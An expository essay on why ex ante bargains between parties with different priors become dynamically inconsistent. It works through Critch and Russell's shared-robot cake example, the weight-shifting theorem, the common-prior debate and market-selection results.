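# Dynamic inconsistency of bargains struck between parties with different priors

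## Why a deal that both sides wanted can come apart

Two parties who disagree about how likely something is can often strike a deal that each expects to gain from, because the terms can depend on what happens. For example, a seller who is sure that a company's sales will grow and a buyer who doubts it can agree on a price that rises with sales. When the evidence comes in, it goes against one of them, and that party then has a reason to want different terms. Economists call a plan dynamically inconsistent when the people who made it would later choose differently, even though they had foreseen and provided for everything that happened. Different beliefs can make a bargain inconsistent in ways that shared beliefs do not. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have each studied part of the problem: what the best such deals look like, what is lost by reopening them, and what could make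 the losing side keep to the terms.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017) give an example in *Servant of Many Masters*. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and a robot that they own together will decide who gets it. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or give each of them half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0, regardless of its colour. But they disagree about what colour it is. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that it is red and a 10% chance that it is green, while Bob thinks the reverse. These are their priors, the probabilities they hold before the evidence in question arrives.

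Suppose they instruct the robot to give Alice everything if the cake is red and Bob everything if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob assigns a probability of 0.9 to green, so he also expects 27. An even split would give each of them 20 for certain, so both prefer the bet. The bet is an ex ante bargain, meaning a deal agreed before the evidence comes in that specifies what the robot should do for each possible observation.

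| Instruction to the robot | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Half each, whatever the colour | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 27 | 27 |
| All to Alice if red, half each if green | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice, whatever the colour | 30 | 0 |

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal makes one party better off without making another worse off, each judging by its own beliefs. The even split fails this test because both parties prefer the bet. The other three rows pass, including the last, in which Bob gets nothing. So efficiency alone is not enough to identify a deal that Bob would sign, as Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier draft of the same work. Efficiency still matters in practice, Critch explained in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, because each side compares the proposed plan with what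 it could get by walking away. If the plan wastes value, one side may walk away even though a better plan would have kept it in the deal.

The colour matters only because the two disagree about it. Critch and Russell compare this to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither bettor would base a decision on the answer, but whoever holds the stakes needs it to decide who gets the money. The disagreement also has to be large enough. Half a cake is worth two thirds of a whole one to each of them, so Alice prefers the bet to half a cake only if she gives red a probability above two thirds, and Bob only if he gives green a probability above two thirds.

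### Once the cake is red

Now suppose the robot looks and sees that the cake is red. Both parties condition on this observation, dropping every possibility it rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The deal is now worth 30 to Alice and 0 to Bob.

The cake is still whole, so Alice and Bob can still bargain. Bargaining at this point, after the evidence but before the final outcome, is called interim bargaining. It cannot lead to a renegotiation in the strict sense, the replacement of a deal with another that every party accepts, as long as Alice can count on the robot to carry out the deal. She would lose any cake that Bob gained, so she has no reason to accept a new one. Bob's only option is to renege, that is, to refuse, without Alice's consent, to carry out the deal. Whether he gains from this depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if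 no deal is reached. If Bob can stop the robot, and nobody eats until the two agree again, the disagreement point is zero for both and Alice has to bargain.

How they would then divide the cake depends on the theory of bargaining. The usual choice is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the feasible deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, names it as one of two standard justifications for an even division between two bargainers. For the red cake, an even split gives a product of 20 × 20 = 400, while giving everything to one party gives 30 × 0 = 0. Lotteries do no better. If Alice gets the whole cake with probability *t* and half of it otherwise, the product is (20 + 10*t*)(20 − 20*t*), which falls as *t* rises from zero. They would therefore cut the cake in half.

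Alice and Bob would have cut a green cake the same way, because the colour does not affect what either of them gets from eating it. If they both expect this, the value of the bet to each of them falls from 27 to 20, which is no more than they could have had by splitting the cake evenly without a bet.

By Alice's prior, reopening the deal lowers her expected payoff by 7. There is a 10% chance that the cake is green, in which case reopening the deal raises her from 0 to 20, an expected gain of 2. There is a 90% chance that it is red, in which case Bob's reopening it cuts her from 30 to 20, an expected loss of 9. Bob's calculation is the same with the colours swapped. Each is 90% confident of being the one who will want the deal kept, so at the start both have a reason to bind themselves and each other to it. Commitment means any arrangement that makes a party carry out a deal it would later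 prefer to break. In the example the robot provides it, as long as neither owner can reach the switch. Critch and Russell expect contracts of this kind to help negotiations only if the parties "remained willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets have been settled".

### Three failures under one name

The phrase "dynamic inconsistency" covers at least three different failures here, and a cure for one need not touch the others.

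One way a deal can fail is that a party wants to renege. Bob wants to renege once he learns the cake is red, even though his tastes have not changed and he has conditioned correctly. A lone planner who conditions in this way doesn't have this problem, because the steps of the planner's best policy are still the best ones when the time comes to take them (a standard result that Critch and Russell use in their proof). Bob has it because he agreed to give up the cake if it was red in exchange for getting all of it if it was green, and once he knows it isn't green, he has nothing to gain from keeping the agreement. An updateless agent, which carries out the policy its prior ranked best instead of choosing again after each observation, would still give up the cake.

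A bargaining rule can also pick different deals at different times, even when nobody acts in bad faith. Before the robot looks, the Nash bargaining solution, with each party's expectation taken under its own prior, selects the bet. The product of the two expectations is 27 × 27 = 729 for the bet, against 400 for the even split and 522 for the deal that is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob. After the robot looks, the same rule selects half each. A committee that meets after every new report and sincerely seeks a fair compromise each time would behave like this. *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo, 2023) studies such a case, in which experts with different priors choose a treatment by Nash bargaining after a dataset has become public, and compares this with the procedure they would have settled on beforehand.

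The remaining failure can occur even if nobody reneges or renegotiates. Suppose the robot is instructed to look at the cake, work out each owner's expected utility given what it has seen, multiply Alice's by a fixed bargaining weight *r* and Bob's by 1 − *r*, and choose the action with the largest sum. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it in half scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, Bob gets all of it if *r* is below one third, each owner gets half if *r* is between one third and two thirds, and Alice gets all of it if *r* is above two thirds. The bet requires giving the whole cake to Alice for one colour and to Bob for the other, and no single *r* produces both results.

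When Alice's weight is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and the robot could break the tie by colour. Critch and Russell rule this out as a way to carry out the bet. At one third, the tie is between halving the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can expect at most 20. At two thirds, Bob can expect at most 20 for the same reason. Every robot with fixed weights therefore leaves at least one owner below 27. To carry out the bet, the robot would have to shift weight, as evidence arrives, toward the owner whose prior predicted that evidence better.

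This last failure is easy to overlook because fixed weights look consistent. A robot that always weighs its two owners equally never changes its aims, but it will cut the red cake in half even though both owners, when they set it up, would have preferred that it didn't. A court that enforces contracts can stop Bob from reneging, but it can't help owners who gave the robot the wrong objective.

### What insurance has in common with the bet, and what it lacks

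The losing side of a bargain may want to get out of it even when both sides have the same priors. For example, a homeowner and an insurer may agree exactly on the chance of a fire. If there is no fire that year, the owner has paid a premium and received no payout, and if there is one, the insurer would rather keep its money.

The incentive to renege also arises in a variant of the cake example where Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. Each owns a cake, and both believe that exactly one of the two will spoil, with even odds as to which. Without a deal, each expects 0.5 × 30 = 15. If they agree to share whichever cake survives, each gets 20 for certain. But if Bob's cake then spoils, Alice gets 30 by keeping hers and 20 by honouring the agreement, so she wants to renege, as Bob did over the red cake.

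A robot with fixed weights can still carry out this agreement, however. With equal weights, sharing scores (20 + 20)/2 = 20 and letting Alice keep the cake scores 15, so after the bad news the robot still shares the cake, as both had wanted beforehand. Critch and Russell prove more generally that when the parties have the same beliefs, they always assign the same probability to what the robot sees, so the weights in an efficient plan never need to change.

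Whether bargaining again undoes the insurance depends on the disagreement point. If the cake goes to waste unless they agree, the Nash solution is half each, which is what they had already promised. If Alice keeps her cake when talks fail, the disagreement point is 30 for her and 0 for Bob. No division improves on that for both, so she keeps the cake. Since both foresee this, each is back at 15. The red cake is a harder case because the rule undid that deal when only the beliefs had changed. The disagreement point was zero both before and after the robot looked.

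Different priors also change where the gain comes from. Sharing the surviving cake benefits both parties at any single probability between one third and two thirds that Alice's cake survives, so a bystander whose estimate is in that range can agree that both are better off. By contrast, the bet is better than an even split for Alice only if the probability of red is above two thirds, and for Bob only if it is below one third, so any outsider will judge that at least one of them has made a bad bargain. If the cake is red, Bob has bad luck, as Alice's neighbour does when he loses his cake, but the result also favours Alice's opinion over his.

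### Why the priors might differ at all

All this assumes that Alice and Bob can know each other's opinions, discuss them, and still hold probabilities of 90% and 10%. A theorem from *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) makes that puzzling. Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event (their probabilities after conditioning on what each has learned) are common knowledge, then the posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because it requires that both people know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

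The proof starts with the smallest event that is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's information divides this event into cases, and her posterior is the same in every case, so it equals the average over all of them. That average is the probability their shared prior assigns conditional on the event. The same holds for the second person, so the two posteriors are equal.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start with the same uniform prior over the bias, and each tosses the coin once in private. The one who sees heads puts the probability of heads on the next toss at two thirds, and the one who sees tails puts it at one third. When they tell each other these probabilities, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one half. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, they may not agree after one exchange, but they will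 eventually agree if they keep exchanging revised probabilities.

Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them. By Aumann's theorem, that assumption and a common prior cannot both hold in the cake example, so either Alice and Bob have different priors or they have not finished talking.

The game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational people should have the same priors, because people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann conceded that his agreement theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily". He did not think the evidence conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

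Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argues against assuming that people share a prior. Standard expected utility theory derives both utilities and probabilities from each individual's choices separately. Economists accept that utilities are personal, and Morris asks why they do not accept the same of probabilities. He also uses Aumann's theorem against the assumption. Apparently rational people often disagree publicly, so an assumption that rules this out will fail to explain important features of the world.

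That second argument is weaker than it looks, because an open disagreement is not enough to show that priors differ. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman shows that Aumann's proof relies on several unstated premises, including that it is common knowledge which prior the parties share and that each of them updates by conditioning. If any one of these premises is relaxed in a natural way, people with a common prior can openly disagree.

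Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object to a model in which states go to war because their priors about the outcome differ. They ask what this difference would consist of, since it cannot come from education, culture or experience, all of which count as information. Saying that nations fight because they have different priors is, they argue, about as informative as saying that they fight because they like to. They also show that a common prior allows more disagreement than its critics suppose. In one of their examples, two countries both put the chance of victory at one third, learn the same fact, and then put it at one third and one half. But a common prior does not allow both sides to knowingly enter a wasteful bet when they can see a better alternative. By that standard, it would also rule out the cake bet, since an even split has the larger total under any shared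 probability.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, bases his argument on where priors come from. If you learned that an experimenter had adjusted your brain to make you firmly believe that fleas sing, you would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. Hanson formalizes this by giving each agent a "pre-prior", a set of beliefs about which priors agents might have received and in what circumstances. The agent's actual prior must then equal the pre-prior conditioned on everyone having received the priors they did. In symbols, *q*(*E* | *p*₁, …, *pₙ*) = *pᵢ*(*E*), where *q* is agent *i*'s pre-prior and *pᵢ* is that agent's prior.

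The condition requires people who disagree to treat their own priors and each other's differently. Suppose two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in circumstances where a finite universe was more likely, and that the other's prior carries no further information about the matter. Neither can believe that their priors could just as easily have been swapped. Yet the ordinary explanations of why people differ are symmetrical. If there is a gene for optimism, for example, a sibling with more reason to be optimistic is no more likely to inherit it. Hanson concludes that if two Bayesians give similar accounts of how they got their priors, consistency requires those priors to be identical.

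Under this condition, Alice and Bob cannot consistently stay at 90% and 10% if both accept that upbringing made one of them lean toward red and the other toward green, and that upbringing has nothing to do with this cake. But the condition may not bind rational people. The essay *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", though worth careful thought. One possible reply is that every chain of justification ends at a starting point nobody chose, so an arbitrary origin cannot by itself be a reason to give up a prior.

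Filan raised this line of work with Critch and asked whether the set-up of two people disagreeing isn't "crazy". Critch answered that a common prior is extremely unrealistic for people. Whatever we count as a person's prior, it dates from before that person had met most others, and it is shaped by genes and culture. Critch added that people are not Bayesian agents anyway, since they change their minds just by thinking, without any new observation. This reply concerns actual people and does not answer Hanson's argument about what a consistent reasoner may believe, but a theory of bargains between actual companies or states may not need to answer it.

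Critch added that common knowledge of a disagreement is also rare, which bears on his own model. In his experience, people who seem to have reached a lasting disagreement can always uncover some confusion over words or some difference in information if they talk for longer. If so, parties will often sign a bet of this kind before their beliefs have settled, and further talk could shrink or erase the gain they see in it. At 90% for red, the bet is worth 27 to Alice. If a longer talk with Bob brought her down to 70%, it would be worth 21, and below two thirds she would rather have half the cake.

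## What an efficient deal made in advance must look like

Harsanyi proved that if Alice and Bob have the same prior, any efficient joint policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, where *w*₁ is Alice's bargaining weight and *w*₂ is Bob's. They can negotiate the weights once and then give them to the robot. Later evidence changes what the robot expects each action to achieve, but not the weights.

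The theorem relies on a small piece of algebra. When both expectations use the same probabilities, a weighted sum of expectations equals the expectation of the weighted sum:

*w*₁E[*U*₁] + *w*₂E[*U*₂] = E[*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂].

The right-hand side is what a single person whose tastes blend Alice's and Bob's would maximise, so the robot can act as that person would. When Alice and Bob have different priors, their expectations use different probabilities and can't be combined in this way.

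### Sharing risk under different beliefs

Economists worked out the consequences for people who share a risk long before researchers considered robots. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, studied insurance companies that trade parts of their risks with one another. If every company takes the market price as given, the market generally fails to distribute risk efficiently, so Borch concluded that the companies have to negotiate.

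Under an efficient distribution, *k*ᵢ*u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) must be the same for all the companies in each outcome. Here *k*ᵢ is a fixed positive weight for company *i*, and *u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) is its marginal utility, the value it places on a little more money when it already has *c*ᵢ. If *k*ᵢ*u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) were higher for one company than for another, moving a little money to that company in that outcome would raise the weighted sum of expected utilities. The outcome's probability cancels out of the condition because the companies agree on it. *Optimal Risk Exchanges* points out that the form of the agreement in Borch's theory therefore depends on the utility functions and not on the probability distribution.

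When beliefs differ, the probabilities no longer cancel. In *Who should we believe?* (Gollier, 2003), an efficient deal must make λᵢ*p*ᵢ(*s*)*u*ᵢ′(*c*ᵢ) the same for everyone in state *s*, where λᵢ is person *i*'s weight and *p*ᵢ(*s*) is the probability that person *i* gives to the state. Each person's weight is in effect multiplied by the probability that person gave to the state that occurs.

Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981), in *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, give an example of the effect. Two people with logarithmic utility will divide a sum of money *x* after learning a number *s* between 0 and 1. The first thinks all values of *s* are equally likely, a probability density of 1. The second thinks high values are more likely, with a density of 2*s*. With equal weights, the efficient deal gives *x*/(1 + 2*s*) to the first person and 2*xs*/(1 + 2*s*) to the second. They split the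 money evenly at *s* = ½, where their densities agree. At *s* = 1 the second person gets two thirds, and when *s* is near 0 the first gets almost everything.

In its choices among risky projects, this pair acts like one investor whose density for *s* is ½ + *s*, the average of the two. This is special to the example: if one of them has a square-root utility function instead, no single investor with one prior and one utility function matches the pair. A group that shares risk efficiently but has differing beliefs can act like an individual if each member's share is linear in the total. The economist Robert Wilson claimed in 1968 that this condition is also necessary, but Amershi and Stoeckenius showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983) that it is not. The owners of a shared robot therefore cannot assume that one composite owner could replace them.

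Wilson also solved an early case with decisions over time in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967). A syndicate chooses dividends period by period and acts like an individual whose probabilities combine those of its members. Critch and Russell's theorem is far more general, covering a machine that acts over many steps and whose actions may affect what it later observes. They cite neither Borch nor Wilson, although this older work already contained the core of their result, multiplying each weight by a probability.

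### The weight-shifting theorem, step by step

In Critch and Russell's model, a policy specifies what the robot does next after every possible history of observations and actions. The number of steps is finite. Both owners agree on which observations and actions are possible, but each has their own beliefs about how the world produces the observations and their own utility function, which may depend on the whole course of events.

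Start by plotting each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility by her prior on the horizontal axis and Bob's by his on the vertical. The robot can also choose between two policies by lottery at the outset and then follow the winner throughout, which gives each owner the corresponding average of the two expected utilities. The points therefore fill a convex polygon, one without dents. An efficient policy lies on its upper right boundary. Through any such point one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole polygon on one side, and the slope of the line gives two weights, neither negative and together equal to one, for which the policy maximises

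*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂].

The expectation E₁ uses Alice's prior, and E₂ uses Bob's. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum of these expectations with both weights positive is efficient. If one weight is zero, the policy may be inefficient, because a robot that serves only Alice may throw away things that she has no use for but Bob would have liked.

This sum ranks whole policies as judged at the start. We can work out what the robot must do halfway through by imagining a coin, hidden from the robot, that lands heads with probability *w*₁. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's payoff is Alice's utility; if it lands tails, Bob's beliefs and utility apply instead. The robot's expected payoff in this imaginary problem equals the weighted sum above, so an efficient policy for two owners is an optimal policy for one decision problem with a single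 prior.

With a single prior, the robot is in the position of a lone planner, whose best policy remains best at every history that can arise (Bellman's principle of optimality). So at each history the robot should maximise its expected payoff given what it has seen, and what it has seen is evidence about the coin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of heads is now

*w*₁*P*₁(*o* | do(*a*)) / [*w*₁*P*₁(*o* | do(*a*)) + *w*₂*P*₂(*o* | do(*a*))].

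Here *P*₁(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability that Alice's prior gave to the observations so far, taking the robot's actions as fixed. The "do" means that an owner earns weight by predicting what the robot sees and not by predicting what it does. The denominator is the same whatever the robot does next and can be dropped. What remains is the theorem. At every history, the robot must choose the action that maximises

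*w*₁*P*₁(*o* | do(*a*)) · E₁[*U*₁ | history, action] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o* | do(*a*)) · E₂[*U*₂ | history, action].

The robot judges an action's value to Alice by Alice's beliefs and its value to Bob by Bob's. It multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner's prior gave to what happened. If the priors are the same, the multipliers are too, so the owners' relative weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's do. In the cake example, with equal starting weights, seeing red multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90% of the total weight, which is above the two thirds at which the robot gives her the whole cake.

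Nobody has to believe the coin is real. Critch calls it a fiction because it links how the world works to whose utility the robot ought to serve, and the two have no real connection. The arithmetic is the same as in learning from evidence, but Bob's weight falls because he has lost a bet.

The theorem describes every efficient policy but does not determine which one to adopt. Alice and Bob still have to bargain over the starting weights, and even agreeing on those may not settle the choice. Critch points out that policies with quite different splits can tie under the same weights, and that some of them may leave a party with less than it could get by walking away. The standard of efficiency is also open to dispute. According to *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, a gain that each side expects only under its own beliefs is a less compelling reason for a deal than one they both recognise.

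### Sixty signals out of a hundred

The shift can be very large even when the disagreement is modest. Suppose the robot will receive 100 independent signals, each favouring either Alice or Bob, and then divide a sum of money between them. Alice thinks each signal has a 60% chance of favouring her, while Bob thinks it has a 40% chance of favouring her. They start with equal weights.

Each signal that favours Alice multiplies the ratio of her weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each signal that favours Bob divides it by 1.5. If 60 signals favour Alice and 40 favour Bob, the ratio grows by a factor of 1.5⁶⁰/1.5⁴⁰ = 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

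The utility functions determine how each party's share of the money depends on its weight. With logarithmic utility, efficient shares are proportional to the weights. People who are more averse to risk stake less on their opinions. For example, if each has the utility function −1/*c*, where *c* is the amount received, efficient shares are proportional to the square roots of the weights.

| Signals favouring Alice, out of 100 | Alice's weight divided by Bob's | Bob's share, logarithmic utility | Bob's share, utility −1/*c* |
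|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 52 | 5.1 | 16% | 31% |
| 55 | 58 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 60 | 3,325 | 0.03% | 1.7% |

Both would sign this deal willingly, because each expects the other to end up with almost no say. Alice expects about 60 signals in her favour, while Bob expects only about 40, which would give him the 3,300-fold advantage.

The ratio depends only on the difference between the two counts, here 20. It would be the same after 510 favourable signals in 1,000, even though a rate of 51% is almost as far from Alice's forecast as from Bob's. The deal shifts weight to whoever predicted better than the other party, and it can give that person nearly all the weight even if they predicted badly.

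### No change that both would accept

After the 60 signals, Bob would like new terms, but if the original deal was efficient, he cannot find any that Alice would like too. Critch observes that an efficient policy leaves no further bet that both players want and that the policy could settle. More generally, at any history that both parties had thought possible, no change to the deal would appeal to both of them. The proof takes only a few lines.

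Let *h* be a history that could arise under the original deal, with probability *q*₁ by Alice's prior and *q*₂ by Bob's, both above zero. Suppose that at *h* another way to continue is worth *g*₁ more to Alice and *g*₂ more to Bob, each judging by updated beliefs, and that neither gain is negative and at least one is positive. The original deal could have been amended so that the robot continues in this new way if *h* occurs and otherwise acts as before. At the time of signing, the amended deal would have been worth *q*₁*g*₁ more to Alice and *q*₂*g*₂ more to Bob. Since *q*₁ and *q*₂ are both positive, it would have been better for at least one party and worse for neither, which contradicts the assumption that the original was efficient.

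The argument holds however unlikely the history was, as long as its probability was above zero under both priors. Any particular sequence with 60 favourable signals had a probability of about 6 in 10³⁰ under Alice's prior and about 2 in 10³³ under Bob's.

Every change that helps Bob at this history hurts Alice, so the evidence does not create pressure to renegotiate by consent. Bob can gain only at her expense, either by reneging or by persuading everyone to apply a fairness rule again from the new starting point, as happens when the Nash bargaining solution is reapplied to a red cake. A mediator who proposes to "rebalance" the weights after 60 signals is asking Alice to give up part of what she won, however neutral the formula. She may still agree if Bob can block the deal altogether, but only because his threat has worsened what she gets by refusing.

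This problem differs from that of a badly drafted contract. Parties who discover that their contract wastes money can both gain by fixing it. An efficient bet between parties with different priors contains no such waste, so the better they draft it, the less the loser can offer in exchange for relief.

### Where the proof does not apply

The argument assumes that both parties condition on the history and want the same things as before. If one of them changes their mind just from thinking, as people do, the updated beliefs no longer follow from the prior, and both parties may prefer a new deal. The argument also assumes that the original deal was efficient given everything the parties can later trade. If Bob can offer Alice money that the robot does not control, both may gain from renegotiating a deal that was efficient only among the robot's possible policies.

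Events that a party gave zero probability are another exception. If both priors gave a history zero probability, the weighted sum is zero for every action, and Critch and Russell note that an efficient policy can then do anything. It may do something wasteful that both parties would agree to change. If only Bob's prior gave the history zero probability, meaning he claimed to be certain it wouldn't happen, his weight is multiplied by zero and never recovers, however well he predicts from then on. The robot then serves only Alice, and Bob can get only changes that leave her no worse off.

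The theorem requires the owners to work from the same list of possible observations and actions. If something happens that nobody had conceived of, the deal has either no instruction for it or one meant for something else, and the parties may both gain by writing a new instruction. The same is true when a new action becomes possible, such as a technique invented after the signing.

Private information causes a different problem, because the robot can respond only to what it observes. Suppose two companies take turns using a machine. One privately learns that it will not need its turn in March, and the other gets an urgent order for that month. Both gain by swapping turns, but no instruction to the machine could have provided for the swap if the machine observes neither fact. The proof fails at the step where the new continuation is inserted into the original deal. A stable agreement is also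 harder to define in such cases, and *Equilibrium Contracts for Syndicates with Differential Information* (Kobayashi, 1980) needed a new solution concept, based on Aumann's notion of common knowledge, for syndicates whose members know different things.

Private information held before signing also affects which deal the parties choose. If Alice knows that Bob has made observations that she has not, she should treat his opinion as evidence. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for what he knows, but does not say how they would make this trade. The theorem also assumes that the parties state their priors honestly, though they may misreport their beliefs to get better terms.

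### How much influence the worse predictor can lose

Weights that are multiplied with each observation can eventually leave one party with almost nothing. Economists have studied this in markets, where wealth takes the place of the weights. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, found that among traders who choose how much to save and discount the future at the same rate, those who predict accurately end up the most prosperous, and the market drives out the rest. The same thing happens without a market. Blume and Easley (2006) proved in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that in any efficient allocation, discount factors and beliefs alone determine whether a person's consumption vanishes or survives.

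Surprisingly, attitudes to risk do not affect the eventual outcome, although they matter so much in the table above. Suppose that 60% of signals favour Alice in the long run, and that she and Bob divide a fresh sum of the same size after every signal. Efficiency requires the ratio of Bob's marginal utility to Alice's to grow without limit, along with the ratio of her weight to his. Alice can never receive more than the whole sum, so her marginal utility cannot fall below some positive number. Bob's must therefore rise without limit, and if his utility function is a standard one, this happens only as his share approaches zero. His share falls more slowly when aversion to risk is greater, but it still approaches zero.

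Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, express the rule as a survival index, log β − *I*. The discount factor β is the value of a payoff in the next period relative to the same payoff now, and *I* is the relative entropy, which measures how far a person's beliefs are from the truth:

*I* = Σ ρₛ log(ρₛ/ρₛⁱ),

where ρₛ is the true probability of state *s*, ρₛⁱ is person *i*'s probability for it, and the sum runs over all the states. When observations are independent and their true probabilities stay constant, anyone with a lower index than somebody else eventually vanishes. If the true rate is 60%, *I* is zero for Alice and about 0.081 for Bob, so he vanishes if they are equally patient.

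A party with wrong beliefs can survive by being more patient. If Alice's discount factor is 0.90, Bob survives with one of 0.976, and with anything higher he ends up with everything, even though Alice's beliefs are right. If hers is 0.95, he cannot survive with any discount factor below one. If the true rate is 50%, the two are equally wrong, and both survive if they are equally patient. Blume and Easley's conference paper *The Market Organism* (2006) implies that each would then repeatedly come close to having everything and close to having nothing.

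Bob loses so much partly because his prior gives no weight to Alice's theory that the rate is 60%, so he keeps predicting 40% whatever he sees. If he had started with a one-in-ten chance that her theory was right, he would have given any sequence of signals at least a tenth of the probability she gave it, and the ratio of her weight to his could never have grown by more than a factor of ten. Giving her theory some weight limits his losses, but it also reduces what he can expect to win. This agrees with Blume and Easley's finding that, other things being equal, markets favour people who learn by Bayes' rule and whose priors do not exclude the truth.

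These results require that people can bet on every contingency and that the total to be divided stays within bounds. When some bets are impossible, the conclusion can fail. *The Market Organism* describes a case in which an excessively optimistic trader saves too much and so comes to dominate. A contract that covers only a few contingencies may therefore not reduce the worse predictor's share to zero.

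The models also assume that everyone carries out the deal. Blume and Easley explain that, in one standard reading, traders settle all their plans at the start and then carry them out as events unfold. With logarithmic utility, Bob would have to carry out a plan that leaves him three ten-thousandths of the money after 60 signals. The weight-shifting theorem gives him no reason to do so. Critch and Russell make his willingness a condition, and leave to future work the case in which the owners keep some control over the system after building it.

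## What is lost when the parties bargain after seeing the evidence

Suppose the owners keep some control and agree on what to do only after each observation. Alice and Bob would then halve every cake, and each would lose 7, judged by their own prior. But an outsider who thinks red and green equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each owner, less than the value of half a cake, and would be glad they had reopened the deal.

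Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo study a case in which an outsider cannot take that view. Their parties are experts who want the same result and disagree only about how to get it. If the experts bargain late, they can all end up worse off whatever the truth turns out to be. Their decision rule is then inadmissible, meaning that another rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Even an outsider who shares none of their priors can see that they should avoid such a rule.

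Such disagreements can persist even with a great deal of data. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo mention research on the death penalty in which the estimated net effect of one execution ranges from 20 lives saved to 60 lives lost across models that differ only in plausible assumptions.

### Two doctors and a test

Carol and Dan have to choose a treatment for a disease that is either bacterial or viral. They care equally about the patients and would agree on the treatment if they knew the cause, but Carol is 80% sure that the disease is bacterial and Dan is 80% sure that it is viral. A laboratory is about to announce the result of a test that both accept is right 70% of the time, whichever the cause.

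The disagreement point is the status quo. Let *G*₁(*t*) be the gain over it that Carol expects by her prior from *t*, a rule with a treatment for each possible result, and *G*₂(*t*) the gain that Dan expects by his. Ex ante Nash bargaining selects the rule that maximises

*G*₁(*t*) × *G*₂(*t*).

Interim Nash bargaining selects, once they have seen a result *s*, the treatment that maximises

*G*₁(*t* | *s*) × *G*₂(*t* | *s*).

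Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo treat ex ante bargaining as the ideal but interim bargaining as more natural, because a group that bargains ex ante has to plan for every dataset it might see and then resist every attempt to renegotiate. Some institutions come close to the ideal, such as the journals and federal agencies that increasingly enforce pre-analysis plans, in which researchers commit to a method before they see the data.

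Suppose the doctors can combine an antibacterial and an antiviral drug in different proportions. A combination improves a patient's health by *x* if the disease is bacterial and by *y* if it is viral. The doctors can choose any combination with *x*² + *y*² ≤ 1. Doing nothing gives an improvement of zero in either case. The test then shows that the disease is bacterial.

| What the doctors do | Gain if bacterial | Gain if viral |
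|---|---|---|
| Choose without any test | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Follow the rule they agreed beforehand | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Bargain after the result | 0.84 | 0.54 |

After a viral result, the two columns are swapped. If the disease is bacterial, the test is right 70% of the time, so the rule gives an average gain of 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.39, or about 0.76. Bargaining after the result gives 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.54, or about 0.75. The figures are the same if the disease is viral. The loss is small here, but it occurs in both states, so bargaining after the result is inadmissible.

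### Whose opinion counts for more

To see where the loss comes from, consider a small change to the treatment. It alters the logarithm of the Nash product by

Δ*G*₁/*G*₁ + Δ*G*₂/*G*₂,

where Δ*G*₁ and Δ*G*₂ are the changes in what Carol and Dan expect to gain. At the best deal, no feasible change can make this sum positive. Each Δ*G* is an average over the possible causes, taken with that doctor's probabilities, so the whole sum is proportional to the change that a single person would expect if that person's belief were

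π = *m*₁*p*₁ + *m*₂*p*₂.

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the doctors' beliefs, and the weights *m*₁ and *m*₂ add up to one and are proportional to 1/*G*₁ and 1/*G*₂. The doctors act as if they had left the decision to an imaginary person who averages their opinions, giving more weight to whichever doctor expects to gain less from the treatment. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo call this person the Nash planner.

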